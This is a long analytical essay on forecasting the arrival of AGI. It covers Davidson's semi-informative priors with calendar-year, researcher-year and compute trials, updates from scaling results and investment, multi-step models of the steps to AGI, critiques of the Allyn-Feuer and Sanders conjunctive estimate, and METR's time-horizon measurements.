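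The result depends heavily on that last assumption, which Davidson acknowledged was not trivial. A forecaster could instead give every researcher-year the same chance of success. If total researcher-years x grow exponentially at rate g, then x′ = gx, and with one virtual success the hazard is gx/(b + x), where b is the number of virtual failures, which rises towards g as x grows. With the workforce growing by 11% a year, the hazard would settle at about 10% a year and stay there even after a thousand years of growing but unsuccessful research. Davidson rejected this version because continued failure never lowers the annual probability, and because it puts most of the probability into a couple of decades, which would require far more knowledge of AGI's difficulty than he thought anyone had.

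He needed a first-trial probability for the 1% steps, and chose it so that the forecast would match the calendar-year version if AI research had grown like a typical field. He used 4.3% a year for typical growth, the average growth rate of the effective number of researchers in US research and development from 1930 to 2014. His figure for AI was 11%, based on two decades of growth in peer-reviewed AI papers. Estimates from other sources ranged from 3% to 21%.

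A short illustrative calculation reproduces his central result. Growth of 4.3% gives 4.2 steps a year and growth of 11% gives 10.5, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per ordinary year, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, compared with 4.2% when counting calendar years. The forecast rises by less than a factor of two and a half because faster growth also means that more attempts have already failed.

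The growth rate taken as typical matters about as much as the growth rate of AI itself. If Davidson had used 8.6%, the rate of the fastest-growing fields in his source, the central figure would have been 5.1%. Trials also lag behind hiring. When the workforce starts growing faster, the total stock of researcher-years takes time to catch up, so a hiring boom raises the hazard gradually.

### Training compute

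For compute, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. His definition assumes that progress towards AGI comes from larger training runs.

To set the first-trial probability, Davidson estimated X, the number of doublings of training compute that are equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years. Efficiency therefore doubled about 5.5 times while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He used 5 as his central value for X.

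He began the count with one dollar's worth of compute at 1956 prices. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and the largest training run, for GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. As an illustration, if each 1% increase in compute is one step, these inputs imply a first-trial probability of about 1/6,300 and about 4,090 failed steps by the end of 2020. Those failures lower the expected chance of AGI per step to about 1/10,400. The annual chance would then be 0.3% at 35 steps a year and 1.5% at 160.

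Davidson put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 7% if spending on the largest run reached $100 million and 13% if it reached $100 billion, which he averaged to roughly 10%. His final central figure for compute was 15%, mainly because he gave half the weight to versions that count failures only from the recent point when training runs reached a scale suggested by estimates of the brain's computation.

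| Trial definition | Low first-trial probability | Central | High first-trial probability | High, with failures counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years, 1% rise | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Training compute, 1% rise | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are Davidson's chances of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. The low and high columns also use cautious and aggressive forecasts of how fast the inputs will grow, and the central and high compute figures already include some late starts. Epoch AI considered the upward adjustments from these trial definitions, together with the reference classes, the most important part of the framework. Growing inputs do little to raise the estimate of a forecaster who began as a sceptic, and at the low end all three definitions give 2% or less.

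The estimate of X is a weak point because it rests on one image benchmark. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling tenfold every two years. Over seven years that would be nearly 12 doublings. If total researcher-years again doubled once, X would be about 11. Davidson's own results for an X of 10 are 4.4% with conservative spending and 8.1% with aggressive spending, so news of faster algorithmic progress unexpectedly *lowers* the compute forecast. This is because his method holds the value of a researcher-year fixed, so if each researcher-year produces more compute efficiency, each step of compute must be worth less. A forecaster who thinks faster algorithms bring AGI closer has to raise the value of a researcher-year separately.

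### Compute since 2020

Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall another hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. For spending on the largest training run of 2036, he used $100 million as a conservative case, $1 billion for his overall central estimate and $100 billion as an aggressive case. He considered $100 million conservative because the largest run was already within one and a half orders of magnitude of it, but gave it slightly more weight than $100 billion. With the assumed fall in price, the largest run in 2036 would use about 2,200, 22,000 or 2.2 million times as much compute as GPT-3 in the three cases.

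Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year in the deep learning era, according to 80,000 Hours. If the largest run had grown exactly fourfold a year from GPT-3 onwards, it would have passed Davidson's conservative 2036 level in 2026, and would pass his central level around the end of 2027 and his aggressive level in 2031. Spending has also moved ahead of his central case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, projected a cost of about $10 billion for a run of the size current trends would reach around 2028. That is ten times Davidson's central figure for 2036 and a tenth of his aggressive one.

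The fourfold figure is a long-run average, not a measurement of any 2026 model. 80,000 Hours also reports that pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, has recently scaled somewhat more slowly because developers found other uses of compute more effective. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, grew from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to a majority of it. Developers also let models compute for longer when answering, but Davidson's trials exclude this because they count only the compute used in development.

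Even so, the comparison supports a clear downward correction. At fourfold annual growth, the six years from 2021 to 2026 contain about 840 steps, which would have taken 24 years at the pace of Moore's law. On Davidson's central compute settings, a forecaster who expected in 2020 that compute would grow fourfold a year until 2030 and then double every two years would have put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 13%. The same forecaster would now put it at 6.4%, because about half of the steps expected by 2036 have passed without AGI.

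### When growth slows

The table continues the illustration from the end of 2026, using Davidson's central settings with failures counted from 1956.

| Growth of training compute after 2026 | 1% steps, 2027–2036 | Hazard in 2027 | Hazard in 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year throughout | 1,393 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Fourfold a year to 2030, then doubling every two years | 766 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6.4% |
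| Doubling every two years throughout | 348 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

With steady fourfold growth, the hazard falls by about a tenth over the decade. If growth slows after 2030, the hazard drops from 1.2% to 0.3% within a year, while the expected chance per step hardly changes. In that case, about three-quarters of the ten-year probability lies in the first four years. To keep the hazard from falling, growth would have to accelerate slightly, from fourfold in 2027 to about 4.07-fold in 2028.

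80,000 Hours argues for such a peak, although it defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans and relies on much more than training compute. It argues that improving AI performance requires exponential growth in investment and in the research workforce, and that companies cannot keep up the current rates much beyond 2030. If each training run costs ten times more than the last, the cost soon exceeds any company's budget. The article concludes that people will probably either build AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow considerably, though it admits this is a simplification.

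This is a reasonable claim about when the hazard peaks, but it gives little information about how high the peak is. In the illustration above, the hazard never exceeds 1.2% a year. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. That estimate has to come from other evidence, mainly trends in what AI systems can do.

The main way to avoid the slowdown is for AI systems to do the research. Davidson's researcher-years come from people, but if AI systems could stand in for researchers, effective research effort could keep growing after companies ran out of people to hire, and the hazard could stay high or rise. Without such a substitute, the number of trials per year keeps shrinking even if nobody leaves the field, because a constant workforce adds a smaller percentage to its total experience each year. Davidson calculated that if AI research grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and the workforce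 then stayed constant, the chance that AGI had still not arrived would be 67% after 150 years of effort and 51% after 10,000 years.

### Scaling results as evidence for the compute clock

The forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each of the three trial definitions. Davidson thought the researcher-year and compute definitions relied on speculative reasoning, which counted against them, but also used more information. He found the two considerations about equally persuasive, so he weighted the three definitions equally. His central estimate gives each definition 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

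A forecaster can use scaling results to adjust these weights. A scaling law is a regular relationship between training compute and performance. In language models, each tenfold increase in compute has brought a steady gain on many benchmarks. Researchers had published such laws by 2020, and GPT-4 later continued the pattern. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI trained a coding model with 100,000 times more compute than an earlier version, and it solved progressively harder problems that were not in its training data. Such results are more likely if compute drives progress towards AGI than if progress depends mainly on the passing of time.

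An illustrative calculation uses Davidson's central figures for 2036. Weights of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% on forecasts of 4%, 8%, 15% and zero give

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1%.

Suppose the scaling results were four times as probable under the compute clock as under each of the alternatives. Multiplying the compute weight by four makes the weights 30, 30, 120 and 10 out of 190. The compute clock now has 63% of the weight, and the average is 11.4%.

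A larger likelihood ratio adds little. A ratio of 10 gives 13.1%, and a ratio of 100 gives 14.8%. Even the strongest evidence cannot raise the result above 15%, because an average of forecasts is never higher than the highest of them. Scaling results can support a forecast of 30% by 2036 only if the forecaster started with some weight on a model that gives at least 30%. The highest figure in Davidson's table is 28%, which he reached by combining a high first-trial probability, a late start and aggressive spending.

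Whether 4 is a fair ratio depends on what each clock implies about benchmarks, which is very little. The calendar clock concerns only when AGI arrives, so it is consistent with AI systems improving smoothly with compute on every test while some missing idea holds up AGI. Taking that possibility seriously favors a ratio closer to 1. There is also evidence for the researcher-year clock. 80,000 Hours reports that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, with a factor of about four from more compute and about three from better algorithms. The systems that learned to reason in 2024 and 2025 depended on a new training method, and DeepSeek spent only about $1 million worth of compute on that stage of its R1 model. Giving the researcher-year clock a ratio of 2 alongside the compute clock's 4 lowers the forecast from 11.4% to 10.9%.

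Reweighting also does not change the chance of AGI per step. A forecaster who thinks scaling results show that AGI is easier than it seemed, and not only that compute is the right thing to count, needs the previous section's milestone calculation, with the waiting time measured in steps of compute. Suppose people began attempting a milestone at the end of 2020 and reach it at the end of 2026, and that it is five times as likely per step as AGI. The milestone adds one success and 5 × 836 steps of waiting to the count. With fourfold growth until 2030 and a doubling every two years afterwards, the compute clock's forecast for 2036 rises from 6.4% to 9.2%. The break-even ratio here is about 13.

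### Reweighting on failure

Davidson reweighted his update rules, but only on the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. He placed a hyperprior, a prior over several priors, on the rules and moved weight away from those that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability. In his simplest example, one rule gave a 50% chance of no AGI by that date and another gave 25%, so equal starting weights become 67% and 33%.

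He first thought this step was optional, but changed his mind because fixed weights lead to contradictions. He imagined a button and two theories about it. On one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and on the other, the button never makes a sound. Someone who thinks the theories are equally likely must give a 50% chance that the button will never sound. But if they keep the weights fixed after each silent press, every press has a 25% chance of a sound, so the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 58%. These probabilities contradict each other, and anyone who bet according to both could be made to lose money for certain.

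The failure to develop AGI so far shifts weight away from clocks that count attempts faster. With the central settings, the calendar clock gave an 82% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, while the compute clock gave about 61% because rapid growth in compute meant many more attempts over the same years. If the two clocks start with equal weights, the compute clock ends with 43%, and Davidson's combined forecast for 2036 falls from 8.4% to 7.8%. If X is 1, meaning that a doubling of compute counts as much as a doubling of research effort, the compute clock's weight falls to 23% and the combined forecast falls from 13% to 8.3%. On that compute clock, the failure also raises an initial 20% weight on AGI being impossible to 50%.

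According to Davidson, the hyperprior tends to lower forecasts above 10% to between 5% and 10% and has almost no effect on forecasts below 5%. It also has very little effect on rules that start counting late, because those rules include few failures. The choice of start date therefore still has a large influence on the forecast. A rule that leaves out the earlier decades of failure can keep a high first-trial probability, and the hyperprior will not penalise it.

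Even modest evidence from scaling can cancel the effect of the 64 years of failure on the relative weights of the compute and calendar clocks. To do this, scaling results need only be 1.4 times as probable under the compute clock as under the calendar clock. A forecaster who updates only on failure will lean towards the calendar clock, whatever larger training runs achieve.

### Investment as evidence

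In Davidson's model, growth in an input only increases the number of trials. But it may also be evidence about the chance of success per trial, since people tend to spend more on research that is going well. Davidson listed this omission as a drawback of all his researcher-year definitions. He wrote that recent rapid growth in the number of AI researchers was evidence of impressive progress, but that none of the definitions modelled it. His isolated observer learns each year that the field is growing fast, but doesn't treat that growth as evidence of progress.

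The same gap affects his spending cases. He noted that spending $100 billion would be plausible only if earlier investment had produced promising and profitable results. Very large training runs are therefore more likely in worlds where AGI is easier to develop. Because he used the same distribution for the chance of success per trial in the conservative and aggressive cases before averaging the results, his calculation somewhat understates the total probability.

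*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". A forecaster could treat growth in investment as evidence about when AGI will arrive. For illustration, if spending growth as fast as that of 2021 to 2026 had a 60% chance given AGI by 2036 and a 30% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio of 2 would raise Davidson's 8% to about 15%. The forecaster could legitimately count the money as extra trials too, because the number of trials and the chance that each one succeeds are separate quantities.

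A ratio that large is hard to defend, though. Companies can earn good returns from AI systems that fall well short of AGI, and 80,000 Hours reports that frontier models already bring in more than $100 billion a year in revenue. Large investment is therefore probable whether or not AGI is near. Investors also see the same scaling results as forecasters. If published results fully explained their spending, a forecaster who had already updated on those results would learn nothing more from the spending, and the correct ratio would be 1. Only information that investors have and outsiders lack, such as unpublished results, can justify a higher ratio. Some investors are also following other investors or AGI forecasts, and a forecaster who updates on their spending for that reason is counting someone else's prior as evidence.

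## Treating AGI as several required steps

In every version of the prior so far, AGI is a single event that could happen on any trial, including the first. Davidson found this unrealistic because AGI surely had a better chance of arriving in 1970 than in 1957. He extended his model so that AGI requires several achievements. These could be abilities, such as human-level vision, language and planning, or breakthroughs, such as better memory or learning from fewer examples. A single-event model is accurate only if these achievements are so closely correlated that they amount to one, and he thought forecasters should give some weight to the possibility that they are not.

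### Independent achievements, all needed

In Davidson's conjunctive model, people work on all the steps at the same time, and AGI arrives when the last one is complete. Each step has its own semi-informative prior, with its own unknown chance of success per year. With one virtual success and β virtual failures, the chance that a given step is complete within N years is N/(β + N). The steps are independent, so the chance that all k of them are complete is

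[N/(β + N)]^k.

Davidson gave AGI as a whole a first-trial probability of 1/300. If each of five steps had that probability, the chance of AGI within 100 years would be about 0.1%. He thought 25% was reasonable, so he raised the first-trial probability of each step as the number of steps grew, to 1/100 with two steps, 1/60 with three, 1/30 with five and 1/17 with ten.

This changes how the hazard (the chance of AGI in a given year if it has not arrived before) varies over time. The table gives an illustrative calculation.

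| Year of research | One step at 1/300 | Two independent steps at 1/100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| 33 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 70 | 0.27% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.27% |

AGI in the first year would require both steps to succeed in that year, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The hazard then rises because it becomes more likely that one step has been completed and only the other is missing. It peaks around year 70, which is 2026 if research began in 1956, then slowly falls because any step still missing after so long is probably a hard one. The earlier proof that the hazard can only fall does not apply here because it assumed a constant chance of AGI, while in this model only the chance of each step is constant.

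Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which each step can start only when the previous one is complete and at most one step can succeed per year. If AGI requires ten steps, it cannot arrive before the tenth year. The hazard stays low for longer than in the conjunctive model and rises higher afterwards. With ten steps, it overtakes the single-step hazard after about 50 years. More steps delay the rise further. Davidson would not endorse a version that delayed it for too long, because he thought nobody in 1956 could reasonably have claimed that AGI needed too many steps to arrive by 2020.

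### Why the 2036 figure barely moves

The conjunctive model gives somewhat higher probabilities for 2036 than the original. Davidson kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same in each row of this table and varied the number of steps.

| First-trial probability if AGI is one step | AGI by 2036, one step | Two steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
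| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The figures rise because the model takes probability away from the early decades and, since the 100-year total is fixed, moves it to later ones. They rise only slightly because the model uses just one fact about the state of AI in 2020, that at least one step was missing, and no information about how many steps remained.

In the two-step case, each step has a 39% chance of being complete by the end of 2020. If AGI has not arrived by then, there is a 56% chance that one step is missing and a 44% chance that both are. The chance of completing whatever is missing by 2036 is 8.9% if one step remains and 0.8% if both do. The probability-weighted average is 5.4%. A forecaster who could tell in 2020 how many steps were missing would have moved from that average to 8.9% or 0.8%.

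The result also depends on keeping the 100-year figure fixed. Davidson kept it fixed because he thought his first-trial probability already allowed for AGI needing several things at once, as many of the past technologies he compared it with probably did. Someone whose first-trial probability does not allow for this should lower it before adding steps. Fixing the chance of AGI over a longer period can also give a very low forecast for 2036. Davidson's example used 100 steps, a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and a fixed chance of AGI over 500 years. He thought this combination deserved some weight but not confidence, so he gave slightly more weight to AGI being impossible.

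### When the number of missing steps is known

Davidson left judgements about how many steps remained out of his main forecast because they depend on what AI research has achieved. In an appendix, he showed how much they could matter. He assumed that a known number of independent steps were still missing at the end of 2020, gave each a first-trial probability of 1/2, as Laplace's rule does, and counted failures on each from 1956.

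| Steps still missing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AGI by 2120 | 61% | 37% | 22% | 14% | 8% |

Each missing step has a 16/81 chance of being completed by 2036, so each extra step divides the 2036 forecast by about five. The 2120 forecast falls much more slowly because even hard steps have time to be completed within a century.

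These forecasts don't depend on how many steps AGI needed originally. The conjunctive model treats the steps as independent, so success on one carries no information about the difficulty of another. In Davidson's example, AGI needed 1,000 steps, of which 997 are complete. The model gives 0.8%, the same as if AGI had only ever needed three steps, though common sense suggests that the last three will probably follow soon.

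Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps have the same unknown rate of success. If 997 of them succeeded within 64 years, that rate must be high, about 9% a year. For example, a forecaster who started with no firm view of the rate would see a little under a 50% chance of completing the last three by 2036.

Davidson called independence "fairly unrealistic", although he noted that a conjunctive model would still be better than a single-event one if independence held approximately for just two of the steps. He also suggested, without modelling it, that people might have been attempting the missing steps for only a few years. With so short a record of failure, the forecast would depend almost entirely on how hard the steps seemed at the start. Under Laplace's rule, three steps that people had attempted for five years would have a 38% chance of all succeeding by 2036. If each had a first-trial probability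 of 1/60 instead, the chance would be 0.8% again.

### Steps with a shared difficulty

The two extreme assumptions are that the steps' rates are independent and that all steps share a single rate. To calculate both cases, suppose that AGI needs three steps in sequence, and that the prior on each step's yearly rate λ is Gamma(1, 100 years), which gives an even chance of finishing that step within 100 years. After 64 years, two steps are complete, and the second was finished 10 years ago.

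If the difficulties are independent, only the ten years spent on the last step count. They change its distribution to Gamma(1, 110), and the chance that it succeeds within the next 16 years is

16/(110 + 16) = 12.7%.

If all three steps share one rate, the forecaster can use the whole record. Let T₁ and T₂ be the years that the first two steps took, which add up to 54. The likelihood of the record is

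λe^(−λT₁) × λe^(−λT₂) × e^(−10λ) = λ² e^(−64λ).

Multiplying this by the prior, e^(−100λ), gives Gamma(3, 164). The chance of no success in the next 16 years is (164/180)³, so the chance that the last step succeeds is

1 − (164/180)³ = 24.4%.

Completing the two steps therefore nearly doubles the forecast if the steps share the same difficulty, but leaves it unchanged if their difficulties are independent. This is the single-milestone calculation with c set to 1 and every step required, so completing the last one means reaching AGI.

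Assuming a shared difficulty can also lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 expected each step to take about five years and chose a Gamma(1, 5 years) prior. With the same record, the chance of completing the last step within 16 years is 52% if the difficulties are independent and 47% if they are shared. Sharing lowers the forecast here because two steps took 54 years in total, which is evidence that the whole project is slower than the forecaster expected.

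A forecaster who is unsure whether the steps share a difficulty can average the forecasts from the two cases, weighting each case by its probability given the record. In this example, the record hardly distinguishes the two cases. It is 1.3 times as probable under a shared difficulty if the first two steps took 27 years each, and 1.2 times as probable if they took one year and 53 years. With equal starting weights and a ratio of 1.3, the average forecast is 19%. Two or three breakthroughs are too few to show whether their difficulties are related, so the forecaster has to rely on what people know about how researchers made those breakthroughs.

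### What AI milestones suggest about independence

In the history of AI, progress on one milestone has sometimes been a good guide to progress on others and sometimes not. The IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess, and its success was a poor guide to when machines would write essays or recognise faces. Milestones of that period came from different methods, and a forecaster could have treated them as independent without much error.

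Milestones since about 2020 look much more like steps with a shared difficulty. A single approach, training larger language models on more compute, has brought steady gains on many benchmarks at once. This fits the survey evidence described earlier, in which researchers in 2019 expected many different milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. So many forecasts moving in the same direction would be surprising if the milestones were unrelated, although general excitement about AI could explain some of the change.

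On balance, the recent record supports shared difficulty for the kinds of skills that larger models have already acquired, but it is weaker evidence about the missing steps. Those steps may remain because the common approach does not work on them, in which case their difficulty is at least partly separate. A forecaster who applies the fast pace of completed steps to every missing one is assuming that the missing steps are similar, but they are not a random sample of all the steps. In the example, an estimate between 12.7% and 24.4% seems right, closer to 24.4% if the missing step resembles what models already do and closer to 12.7% if it needs a new kind of data or method.

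### How many steps remain

Davidson thought that modelling uncertainty about the number of steps was perhaps the most interesting way to extend his framework, but left it for future work. The simplest method is to put a probability on each possible number of steps, compute a forecast for each, and average the forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if a forecaster in 2020 thought that one, two, three, four or five missing steps were equally likely, the figures in Davidson's table would give a 5% chance of AGI by 2036. Assuming exactly three steps, the average number, would give 0.8%, so relying on a best guess for the number of steps can make a forecast too low by a factor of six.

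Almost 80% of that 5% comes from the possibility that only one step is missing. Short-term forecasts therefore depend mostly on how likely that is.

The sequential example shows how evidence changes the answer. Suppose that two steps are complete, as before, and that AGI might need three, four or five steps in total. No step after the one in progress has begun.

| Steps still missing | AGI within 16 years, independent difficulties | AGI within 16 years, one shared difficulty |
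|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| Equal weight on each | 4.6% | 9.7% |

Completing the first two steps rules out an AGI that needs only one or two, but it does not change the relative odds of three, four and five steps, because the record so far would be the same in each case. Another year of waiting for the next step does not change these odds either. If a third step succeeds today and AGI still does not exist, that rules out three steps. One or two steps then remain, and if all steps share the same difficulty, the forecast rises from 9.7% to 18.8%.

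Treating AGI as several required steps works only if the forecaster considered enough possibilities at the start. People often discover that an achievement they took to be the last step was not, and they add new steps to the list. If every completed step reveals another missing one, the number remaining does not fall, and completing steps gives little evidence of how close AGI is. To avoid this, the forecaster can give some weight from the beginning to long lists, including steps that nobody has named yet, and then shift that weight as evidence arrives without redefining the target.

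Counting steps also assumes that each step is either done or not. Many abilities improve gradually, and continuous measures often describe them better.

### Ten conditions for transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, lists the required steps and estimates the probability that each is met by 2043 if the earlier ones are. They consider AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less, a more demanding target than Davidson's.

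| Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
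| Delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The estimates multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that reaching 10% would require unreasonably high estimates and that even 3% seemed unlikely. They expected remarkable progress in AI over the same period and gave much higher odds to dates after 2043. The result is low because there are many conditions, not because any single estimate is tiny; none is below 16%. It also depends heavily on the target. Only the first three conditions are mainly about the AI systems, and the last five, which concern outside events, multiply to 38%. Limiting the target to cognitive work, for example, would remove the robot condition and raise the total to 0.7%.

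Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a product of ten probabilities will almost always be low. They wrote that such a calculation can go wrong by treating related conditions as independent or by ignoring other routes to the same result, and they believed that they had avoided both errors.

### Correlated steps

The probability that ten things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, even if they are closely related. Multiplying the estimates is therefore valid if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that theirs did. They raised some estimates because they thought a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and would already have very cheap and efficient chips. They lowered others because the same world would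 face greater risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics.

It is hard to make this adjustment ten times in a row. Someone who imagines that AI researchers have solved the first four problems should also infer that AI has turned out to be easier than expected, or that AI systems are helping to solve the rest. For illustration, doubling the estimated odds of every condition is a modest correction to each step, but it raises the total forecast from 0.4% to 3.3%, about the level that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought unlikely.

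The largest disagreement was about AI systems that do research. In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that automating research and development would drastically shorten the time to AGI. He considered it one of the most important factors in any forecast. The authors replied that an early AGI cannot speed up the construction of the chips and power needed to train it. They accepted that only its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or human-level AGI that is expensive to run, could help, and did not expect these to enormously increase how fast people build factories.

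This is a good reply if training AGI needs far more hardware than exists. It is weaker against the possibility that AI systems short of AGI improve the algorithms and so reduce the hardware needed, because that would not require building factories first.

### Alternative routes

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, that its forecast was needlessly conjunctive. A shortfall in one area can be made up in another, as when better algorithms compensate for expensive chips. The commenter compared the method to estimating a 1/2⁵, or about 3%, chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers will exceed its average, on the assumption that each number has to exceed its own average. The correct answer is one half, because a high number can offset a low one.

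One of the authors replied that this was not their method, since they multiplied conditional probabilities. That answers the objection about correlation but not this one. If the five numbers are independent, the conditional probabilities are all one half and their product is still 3%. The example is wrong because it replaces the real requirement, a high enough sum, with a stricter one, and conditioning does not fix that. A better defence is that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to define their conditions broadly enough to include every route. The cost condition, for instance, covers any combination of software and hardware that brings the price below $25 an hour. The commenter later conceded that the paper did consider algorithms much more efficient than the brain when estimating that cost, and that it had been unfair to call the omission total, but still wondered what the separate estimates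 for algorithms and learning then represented.

Davidson also proposed adding alternative routes to his model. In his example with three missing steps, each has a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. If people could complete each step in either of two independent ways, the chance for each would rise to 36%, and the chance of completing all three would rise from 0.8% to 4.5%.

On the condition about learning speed, the commenter argued that developers can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel, so that it gathers years of experience much faster. The author replied that this worked for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly and score the result at no cost. By contrast, the author said, self-driving cars were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite massive investment, partly because road simulations are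 imperfect and feedback from real roads is expensive. Sanders later added that the slow part is the repeated cycle of deploying a system, collecting data and training on it. The commenter's argument is stronger for tasks such as programming and mathematics, which an AI system can practise almost entirely on computers, and the author's is stronger for physical tasks. The author conceded that massively parallel training could make a system excellent at AI research first, and that it could learn physical tasks afterwards. That route makes the 40% estimate look low for cognitive work, but leaves the case for slow learning of physical skills mostly intact.

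### Steps overtaken since 2023

A list of conditions is easy to update when one of them is met. Its probability becomes 1, and the others stay the same because they were estimated on the assumption that it would be met. Some people think that AGI has already arrived, and would say that the first condition is met. Replacing 60% with 100% raises the total from 0.4% to 0.7%. If the learning condition is also met, the total is 1.7%, and if an AGI also costs less than $25 an hour to run, it is 10%. Someone who believes that all the software and cost problems are solved would still have to disagree with the remaining estimates to get far above 10%.

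When a step finishes early, changing only its factor understates the update. The later estimates assume only that the algorithms arrive before 2043. The author who replied to the comment said that the learning condition was closely tied to this date, because algorithms that arrived in 2038 would leave only about four years to train AI systems on nearly every human task. If they arrived in 2026, there would be 17 years, so the 40% should rise. The estimates for robots and chips should rise too, because both take years to develop and build.

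It is debatable whether any of the conditions has definitely been met. Training compute has recently shifted towards reinforcement learning, which is evidence that developers have found ways to make it work at scale. But the learning condition covers nearly all human tasks, many of which involve physical feedback, so someone revising the forecast today should probably raise the learning estimate without setting it to 100%. For example, raising it from 40% to 70% and treating the first condition as certain gives a total of 1.2%. This is three times the original total but still far below Davidson's central estimate of 8% for an easier target by a date seven years earlier.

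## Measuring the distance to an uncertain threshold

Instead of counting steps, a forecaster can track a measured quantity, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and estimate when it will reach a level sufficient for AGI. Nobody knows what that level is, so the forecaster has to give it a probability distribution.

### Estimates of the fraction covered

Early versions of this idea had no measurements. Robin Hanson, one of Davidson's reviewers, asked AI researchers how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, and at that pace the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The Median Group, a small research organisation, used the dates of past insights in AI to project how long the remaining ones would take.

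Both methods need somebody to guess the size of the whole project. Davidson remarked that a reliable measure of this kind would make his prior unnecessary. A forecaster who knew the remaining distance and the field's speed would not need a count of failures. Most forecasters today have a good record of the speed but only a vague idea of the distance.

### The hazard of crossing

Let x(t) be the measured level at time t, and let θ be the level that would suffice. Assume that x only rises and that AGI arrives when x reaches θ. The forecaster's uncertainty about θ has a density f, and F(x) is the probability that θ lies at or below x. AGI is still absent at time t only if the threshold is still ahead, which has probability

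S(t) = 1 − F(x(t)).

The hazard is −S′(t)/S(t), as before, which gives

h(t) = f(x(t)) × x′(t) / [1 − F(x(t))].

The hazard is the threshold's probability density at the current level, times the speed of growth, divided by the probability that the threshold is still ahead. If the measured quantity stops growing, x′(t) is zero and so is the hazard.

Davidson's compute clock has the same form, with x counting trials. With one virtual success, the threshold distribution has a very long tail, and f/(1 − F) equals 1/(b + x), where b is the number of virtual failures. This falls as x grows, whereas for a bell-shaped distribution f/(1 − F) always rises. Two forecasters who agree on the data can therefore disagree about whether the hazard is rising or falling, because the one using the bell-shaped distribution claims to know roughly where the threshold is.

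### METR's time horizon

The most widely used quantity for this purpose is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with 50% success. METR pays people with the right expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

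Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a series of the results.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

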